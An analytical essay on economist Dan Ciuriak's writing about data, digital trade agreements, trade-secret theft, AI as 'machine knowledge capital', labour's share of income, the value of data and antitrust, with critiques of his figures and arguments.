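Ciuriak compared this with the history of IP. In the industrial era, countries joined international conventions on patents and copyright one by one, after seeing how the rules worked elsewhere. From 1989, trade agreements spread stronger rules much faster, and Canada accepted them reluctantly at first. Technology companies' share of the Toronto Stock Exchange later fell from about 40 percent to about 1.5 percent. Ciuriak cited this fall as evidence that Canadian innovation had declined, but it does not show that IP rules were responsible.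 The 40 percent figure also comes from the peak of the late-1990s technology bubble.

His strongest claim was that a country that lets data flow out freely gives up its most valuable assets "without compensation". He cited China, whose restrictions had largely kept foreign internet companies out while Tencent and Alibaba each reached a market value of about US$500 billion. He also argued that a company can invent an alternative to a rival's patented technology but has no substitute for the data it needs to train its AI. He called it a hypothesis that this gives large firms an advantage.

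The Chinese example is a poor guide for Canada. Tencent's WeChat service had nearly a billion users and Canada had fewer than 40 million people, so closing the border to data would have reserved much less of it for Canadian companies. "Without compensation" is also too strong, because users receive free services under mode 5, as Ciuriak himself describes it. His more modest argument, that a government should know roughly what its data is worth before it promises to let it leave the country, is more convincing. Canada nevertheless signed the CPTPP in March 2018 with both data provisions intact, and later accepted similar ones in CUSMA.

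### Regulating data and measuring trade-secret theft

If data was not ready for treaties, governments still needed a way to decide which rules to keep domestic. Ciuriak and Ptashkina proposed one in *Towards a Robust Architecture for the Regulation of Data and Digital Trade*, which they posted as a draft in 2019 and CIGI published in April 2020. They pointed out that data carries digital transactions but is also a capital asset and part of the infrastructure of society, so a rule written for one purpose can interfere with another. They grouped the issues under economic value, a society's freedom to make its own choices, and national security. A government could then compare its aims in each area with its trade commitments.

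Their next paper combined Ciuriak's work on IP with his work on data. Companies often cannot patent data and algorithms, so they protect them as trade secrets, which the law recognizes only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. In *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (2021), Ciuriak and Ptashkina examined a widely cited claim that trade secret theft costs advanced economies between 1 and 3 percent of GDP. For the United States, that would mean US$180 billion to US$540 billion a year. American officials had made large-scale theft a central charge against China in the trade war.

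The claim came from a 2014 study that used the costs of other illicit activities, such as drug trafficking and tax evasion, as a guide. Ciuriak and Ptashkina objected that these activities had nothing in common with trade-secret theft except that they were illegal. American courts had awarded only about $100 million a year in trade-secret cases, mostly in disputes that were probably between American companies.

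For their own estimate they borrowed the rate at which American shops lose stock to shoplifting, dishonest employees and supplier fraud. They applied it to what foreigners paid in 2019 to use American IP:

US$128.7 billion × 1.62% ≈ US$2.1 billion

This is about 0.01 percent of American GDP and less than one eightieth of the lowest figure in the official debate. They reasoned that most thefts should be small because owners of secrets, like shopkeepers, spend more to protect more valuable property.

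The comparison with shops is also questionable, because a shop can count its missing stock, while a company may not notice that a secret has been copied. Royalty payments also leave out the secrets that companies refuse to license, which include some of the most valuable. The estimate is therefore more useful for showing how weak the larger figures were than for measuring theft.

Research on the Cold War gives some support to the other side. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson found that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity would have lagged West Germany's by a further 6.3 percentage points. Ciuriak and Ptashkina accepted that espionage can move technology across borders but considered the two Germanys an unusually favourable case. The finding also measures East Germany's gain, not West German companies' losses, which may have been small because Cold War trade barriers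 limited competition between the two economies.

They then looked at lawsuits against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In the dispute with T-Mobile that American prosecutors later revived, Ciuriak and Ptashkina found that the court had awarded $4.8 million in damages but nothing for the trade secrets themselves. They also found no firm evidence that theft had caused the Canadian equipment maker Nortel to collapse. Most secrets leak when employees change jobs, usually within the same country, and this movement helps knowledge spread. Ciuriak and Ptashkina concluded that governments should update and clarify trade-secret law without greatly expanding it.

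### How his view of data treaties changed

By February 2023 Ciuriak was presenting the data rules in CUSMA as an advantage. In *Optimizing North American supply chains in critical technologies* (2023), a chapter for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he described the agreement as an "insurance policy" for companies, which could count on data continuing to move freely within North America while governments elsewhere reconsidered their rules. This mattered especially for AI because, by his account, the AI sector and its supporting industries use data almost twice as intensively as the rest of the economy.

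Ciuriak said he had changed his mind because of the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2020 he had thought the data rules added little to what the three countries were already doing. By 2023 Washington was restricting exports of advanced technology to China, and investors could no longer count on access to American technology everywhere. He expected North America to be the safest place for them. He quoted a line attributed to John Maynard Keynes about changing one's mind when the facts change.

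In both 2018 and 2023, Ciuriak wrote that governments were regulating data with little experience to guide them. He first treated this as a reason for Canada to keep its freedom to regulate, and later as a reason for companies to value a treaty that limited this freedom. The two views are compatible if the gain in investment is worth more than the regulations a government can no longer adopt, but he did not estimate the value of either.

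He was also asking about a different benefit. *Digital Trade* was about whether Canadians would own successful data companies, while the later Brookings chapter was about where companies would invest. An American company opening an AI laboratory in Toronto would count as a success by the chapter's standard, even if the profits and the data went to the United States.

The chapter overstates the earlier evidence in one place. It cites both the US International Trade Commission and Ciuriak's 2020 paper for the finding that CUSMA's gains came mainly from less uncertainty about data. The commission reached that result, but Ciuriak had explained in his paper why he doubted it.

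Ciuriak thought the treaty was not enough. He asked the United States to stop applying national-security tariffs to Canada and Mexico, and argued that "Buy American" rules made the region less attractive to technology companies. He also wanted the three countries to attract skilled workers, set clear terms for research partnerships and agree on a common approach to China.

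## His account of data and AI as capital

Ciuriak divides economic history by the essential capital of each era, and his account of AI builds on that division. He argues that classes and countries fight over the economic rent from that capital. He set out the economics in *The Economics of Data* (2018), a chapter in a CIGI collection. The history is in *Economic Rents and the Contours of Conflict in the Data-Driven Economy*, which he posted in December 2019 and CIGI published in 2020. The table combines the conflicts he described there with the winners he named in *From Gatekeeper to Gameplayer* (2025), a policy paper for IE University in Spain.

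| Era | Essential capital | Who gained | Conflicts over the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrarian | Land | Landed gentry | Wars for territory |
| Industrial | Machinery of mass production | Industrial cities | Wars of mercantilist expansion |
| Knowledge-based, about 1980–2010 | IP | University towns | Disputes over IP |
| Data-driven, since about 2010 | Data | Technology companies' campuses | US–China trade and technology war, taxes on digital platforms |

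Ciuriak conceded that history "allows many narratives to be spun". In his own narrative, he counts modern oil wars among the struggles over rent, even though oil is not one of his essential assets.

### From data to superstar firms

A company that wants to profit from data must first pay for the servers and staff to collect and organise it. After that, each extra customer costs little, so the largest company has the lowest cost per customer, which economists call an economy of scale. Data also brings economies of scope, because records become more useful when a company can compare them with records of another kind. Doubling the number of data sets from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs to compare from 45 to 190. Many platforms also benefit from network effects, since people join the service that others already use.

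These advantages reinforce each other. More data trains better AI, which improves the product and attracts users who supply still more data. Ciuriak expects the resulting superstar firms to dominate their markets worldwide.

He puts most weight on information asymmetry, in which one side of a market knows much more than the other. A company with enough data about its customers can charge each of them close to the most that person would pay, which he describes as Uber's business model. In ordinary markets, buyers find ways to narrow the gap, such as hiring a mechanic to inspect a used car. Ciuriak sees no equivalent for big data. He calls information asymmetry the "original sin" of the data-driven economy, because its leading companies owe their value to what economists regard as a market failure.

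The argument has a problem with ownership because, unlike a barrel of oil, the same data can be used by more than one company. Google and OpenAI both trained language models on much of the public internet, and data that every rival can read should earn no rent. Ciuriak answers that the most valuable data is in private pools that the superstar firms never sell. His answer works well for search and social media, where a company records what its own users do, but less well for language models that learned largely from public text.

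### AI as machine knowledge capital

Data is also used to train AI, and Ciuriak calls the trained systems "machine knowledge capital". The phrase is among the keywords of his 2018 chapter. He explained it more fully in *The Data-driven Economy* (2019), a CIGI brief on Canada's economic strategy that the Global Solutions Initiative also published. In the brief, he expected the first such systems to be narrow but extremely competent programs that do white-collar work. He later wrote that machine knowledge capital is to human skill what robots are to physical labour. Robots are expensive to build and ship, but a trained program costs almost nothing to copy, so its owner could supply the whole world and collect income that now goes to skilled people.

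Jim Balsillie, CIGI's founder, used the term at the IMF in November 2018, nine months after Ciuriak's chapter appeared. This suggests the idea had some influence, though only within the think tank where Ciuriak worked. Ciuriak's 2019 brief in turn cites Balsillie for the idea that data will become the economy's central nervous system.

Ciuriak dates a second phase of the data-driven economy to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the first phase, companies used AI mainly to predict what people would do, which favoured countries with many consumers. Generative AI does the work itself, and in *From Gatekeeper to Gameplayer* he wrote that its economy "doesn't need people, it needs energy". He therefore expected Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to gain influence and the European Union to lose it.

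The need for energy weakens his point about copying. Copying a model is nearly free, but every task it performs uses chips and electricity. A company selling AI work therefore has a running cost that rivals can try to undercut. Some of the rent may also go to chip and power suppliers. Ciuriak partly allows for this by listing the chip designer Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC among the companies that dominate their niches.

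### Effects on work

In his 2025 keynote to Canadian investors, as Benefits Canada reported it, Ciuriak said that "human capital does not scale. AI does scale." An employer must train each person separately, but training one robot trains a million. Factories gained this kind of scale in the industrial revolution, and he expected generative AI to bring it to services, which make up 70 percent of Canada's GDP.

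In his 2019 brief, Ciuriak compared the coming AI shock to skilled workers with the one unskilled workers suffered when China and India joined the world economy. He expected AI to differ in its effect on demand. Chinese and Indian workers spent part of their new wages on imports, which created demand elsewhere, whereas the income from AI goes to its owners and has little direct link to consumption. He therefore expected a growing share of national income to go to capital.

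American income figures fit that forecast. The columnist Jamie McGeever reported in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (2026) that labour's share had fallen to 53.8 percent, the lowest on record, and expected companies and shareholders to receive most of the gains from AI. But Ciuriak says the profit share has been rising since 1980, long before generative AI, so the new low does not show that AI caused it.

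Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output per worker rises from $100 to $120 while labour's share falls from 60 to 55 percent, the average wage rises from $60 to $66. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) proved that automation can raise wages in this way when labour's share starts above a certain level, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. Their proof assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Ciuriak believes that superstar firms have ended both conditions, so the proof is a weaker response to his argument than to the general fear about automation.

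Rosalie Wyonch (2026) disputed the fear of mass job losses in a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, where Ciuriak is also a fellow. About 19 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI, up from 12 percent a year earlier and 6 percent the year before that, and four in ten said AI was not relevant to what they sold. She saw steady growth in adoption with no sign of sudden acceleration, and pointed out that earlier waves of technology had led to new jobs and higher real wages.

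With adoption at that level, a large effect on skilled work could still lie ahead, and the adoption rate is weak evidence of what happens to staff at the companies that do use AI. Ciuriak would also reject the comparison with earlier waves of technology, because he expects generative AI to replace university-trained workers, whom computers made more valuable.

### The $610 billion estimate

In a July 2025 CIGI paper, *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data*, Ciuriak tried to measure the rents from data. He had presented a forerunner, *On the Value of Data* (2023), at a conference in Waterloo. Statistical agencies in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands have valued data by the sum-of-costs method, which adds up what organisations spend to collect and organise it. By this method, US investment in data is about 0.7 percent of GDP a year.

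Ciuriak compares the method with the old theory that a product is worth the labour that went into it. He argues that spending shows what data cost but leaves out the rent that a company earns by using it. As evidence, he cites a calculation that Alphabet had spent a total of $53 billion on research and development since its founding, Microsoft $85 billion and Facebook $14 billion, far less than investors thought the companies were worth.

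His own method starts from profits. Net operating surplus, roughly what businesses earn after paying wages and replacing worn-out equipment, rose from 20.2 percent of American GDP in 1980 to 25 percent in 2023. He attributes the rise before 2010 to traditional IP, such as patents and brands. After 2010, the royalties that Americans collected from abroad fell relative to GDP, but profits kept rising. He assumes that income from traditional IP at home fell at the same rate, and he attributes the profits left over to data.

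| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in foreign IP receipts, 1980–2010 | 0.38 percent of GDP |
| Fall in those receipts, 2010–2023 | 0.15 percent of GDP |
| Share of the earlier rise that was lost | About 38 percent |
| Profits left over for data | 2.2 percent of GDP, or $610 billion a year |
| Value as an asset earning 10 percent a year | $610 billion ÷ 0.10 = $6.1 trillion |

The step from 38 percent to 2.2 percent works if profits had already risen by about 4.2 percentage points by 2010, out of the full rise of 4.8. That 4.2 is a figure worked backwards from his answer:

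what traditional IP kept = 4.2 × (1 − 0.38) ≈ 2.6 points

what is left for data = 4.8 − 2.6 = 2.2 points

The paper contains two slips. The loss in IP receipts is close to four-fifths of their earlier gain in the main text but 38 percent in the appendix. With four-fifths, the same arithmetic would put data at about 4 percent of GDP, or $1.1 trillion, so the published estimate must use the appendix figure. The appendix also gives the $88 billion growth in IP receipts as about 1.7 percent of GDP, when it is actually 1.7 percent of the $5.2 trillion growth in profits, but the estimate does not depend on that number.

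Ciuriak himself raised the main objections to his estimate. American companies moved patents and other IP to Ireland and other tax havens, so part of the fall in receipts reflects tax planning. If the whole fall did, the calculation above would attribute only about 0.6 percent of GDP, or $170 billion, to data. He also attributes all the leftover profit to data, although some of it must be a return on algorithms. On the other hand, data makes machines and staff more productive, and the estimate misses this gain because the accounts attribute it to the machines and staff. He called the estimate "back-of-the-envelope" and the start of a longer effort.

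He then added the 2.2 percent to the 0.7 percent from the sum-of-costs method, for a total contribution of nearly 3 percent of GDP. The two parts differ in kind, because profits are already in GDP. The $610 billion is therefore income that statisticians have counted but not attributed to data, rather than missing output. The total is also modest by the paper's own standard. Ciuriak opened by dismissing earlier estimates of 1 to 3 percent of GDP as measuring a tremor during an earthquake, and his own figure falls at the top of that range.

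Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, instead inferred how much data companies hold from how accurately those companies forecast their revenue, and put the value of data at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The economist John Fernald praised the paper in a comment but thought better forecasting was "surely not the most important" way in which data goes missing from GDP. The two estimates are similar in size but measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

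### Who collects the rent

Ciuriak believes the rents go to very few countries. In the keynote, he said that the American share of global GDP had risen from 24.8 to 32.2 percent in the data-driven era, and that Canada's loss of share was worth US$294 billion in 2025, or 13 percent of its GDP.

The American share Ciuriak gives is too high to be a share of world GDP. In April 2025 the IMF forecast American GDP of about $30.5 trillion and world GDP of about $113.8 trillion, which is a share of 27 percent. Without China's $19.2 trillion, the share is 32.2 percent, so he almost certainly left China out. Leaving it out would fit his argument, since he thinks China has kept its data behind its own firewall.

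The Canadian loss also depends on exchange rates. The Canadian dollar fell from near parity with the American dollar in 2010 to about 70 US cents in early 2025, which lowers Canada's GDP in American dollars even if output stays the same. Ciuriak might reply that the exchange rate belongs in his account, because he told the same audience that technology drives the value of the US dollar.

His other evidence comes from productivity. Between 2000 and 2019, according to figures he took from Statistics Canada researchers, investment in data added 0.35 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, 0.22 in Europe and 0.06 in Canada. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra capital and better-qualified workers do not explain, grew by 0.35 points a year in the United States but fell by 0.10 in Europe and 0.05 in Canada. He inferred that smaller economies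 may have lost money on data because their companies were too small to profit from it.

He acknowledged that this is not proof. Total factor productivity reflects many things, from regulation to oil prices, and Canada invested so little in data that even if all the money had been wasted, that would explain only a small part of its productivity gap with the United States.

### Advice for small open economies

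In 2019 Ciuriak compared the data-driven economy to the board game Monopoly, in which a player who only collects a salary and pays rent eventually goes broke. He wrote that countries would be either rent payers or rent collectors. He wanted Canada to borrow about C$150 billion over five years to invest in technology, and calculated that it could do so without raising its ratio of net debt to GDP.

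He also proposed that governments use public-sector data to help domestic companies, and that they encourage data trusts. A data trust would pool people's data much as a bank pools savings. It would have a legal duty to its depositors, charge companies for access and pay the depositors a dividend. He also argued that governments should examine foreign purchases of young technology companies more closely, because the buyer may take the patents and key staff abroad, and nearby companies then lose the chance to learn from them.

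In the conclusion of his 2020 paper, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2020) reprinted, he urged governments to tone down their talk of national security and values, on which they cannot compromise, and to bargain at the World Trade Organization over how to divide the rents. By 2025 he was advising small economies to form coalitions that could stand up to both the United States and China. He cited Canada's decision to match the 100 percent American tariff on Chinese electric cars, after which the United States still put tariffs on Canadian steel, aluminum and cars.

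The 2025 CIGI paper complicates the earlier advice on spending. Ciuriak argued there that $100 billion spread over 100 companies could reduce productivity, while the same sum in one company could pay off. He even saw an upside to Canada's low investment in data. A government following this advice would have to back a few companies heavily and would need to know how large is large enough. Ciuriak called that threshold "the research question of the hour" but did not estimate it.

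He suggested judging policy by whether Canada produces superstar firms and unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion). At the start of 2025, Canada had 21 unicorns and the United States 690. IE University's *Understanding Machine Knowledge Capital and Its (Geo)political Implications* lists among his recommendations support for domestic generative AI companies that can grow.

### Risk and regulation

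Ciuriak has written much less about AI safety than about rents. In a short passage on harms in the CIGI paper, he calls data the "new plutonium" because of its use in disinformation. He cites an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery AI system to search for toxic molecules, and it generated the nerve agent VX and other lethal compounds. He also mentions the "incalculable risks" of AI that operates beyond human capability, especially when people give it the power to act, as they already do in drone warfare.

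He argues that these harms might be much greater than the commercial value of data, so economists can no longer treat them as minor. But the paper proposes no safety tests, licences or limits on what AI systems may do. It calls for more support for data-driven innovation, because he thinks the benefits to society probably also exceed the profits. He does not explain how a government should weigh the harms against the benefits when it can't measure either.

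*The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust*, published in the *Balsillie Papers* on 15 January 2026, updates an article from February 2024. In it, Ciuriak agreed that so much concentrated wealth is unhealthy for democracy but doubted that antitrust law could fix it. He argued that proposals to make platforms work with one another, examine more mergers or set up a digital regulator would leave the economics of data unchanged. American authorities could split Standard Oil into 34 companies because a barrel of oil kept its value, but a data company's value comes from having everything in one place. Governments also have reason to protect these companies because they see them as national champions in the rivalry between the United States and China.

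Ciuriak considered whether AI itself might reduce the concentration of power. Small companies can now rent computing power and build their own AI products, much as small manufacturers used the first personal computers to design goods. So far, he wrote, this has not spread economic or political power, because a few companies still control the training data, the most advanced models, the computing infrastructure and the distribution channels.

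His CIGI paper contains one example of a remedy that does not break up companies. German regulators require dominant insurers to share their risk data with competitors. Ciuriak used this to show that data has long concentrated markets, but it also shows that a regulator can reduce an information asymmetry that the market would not correct. The rule might not be easy to apply to Google, because insurance risk data is far simpler than the data Google holds and sharing search histories would raise privacy problems. He did not consider this remedy in the antitrust paper.
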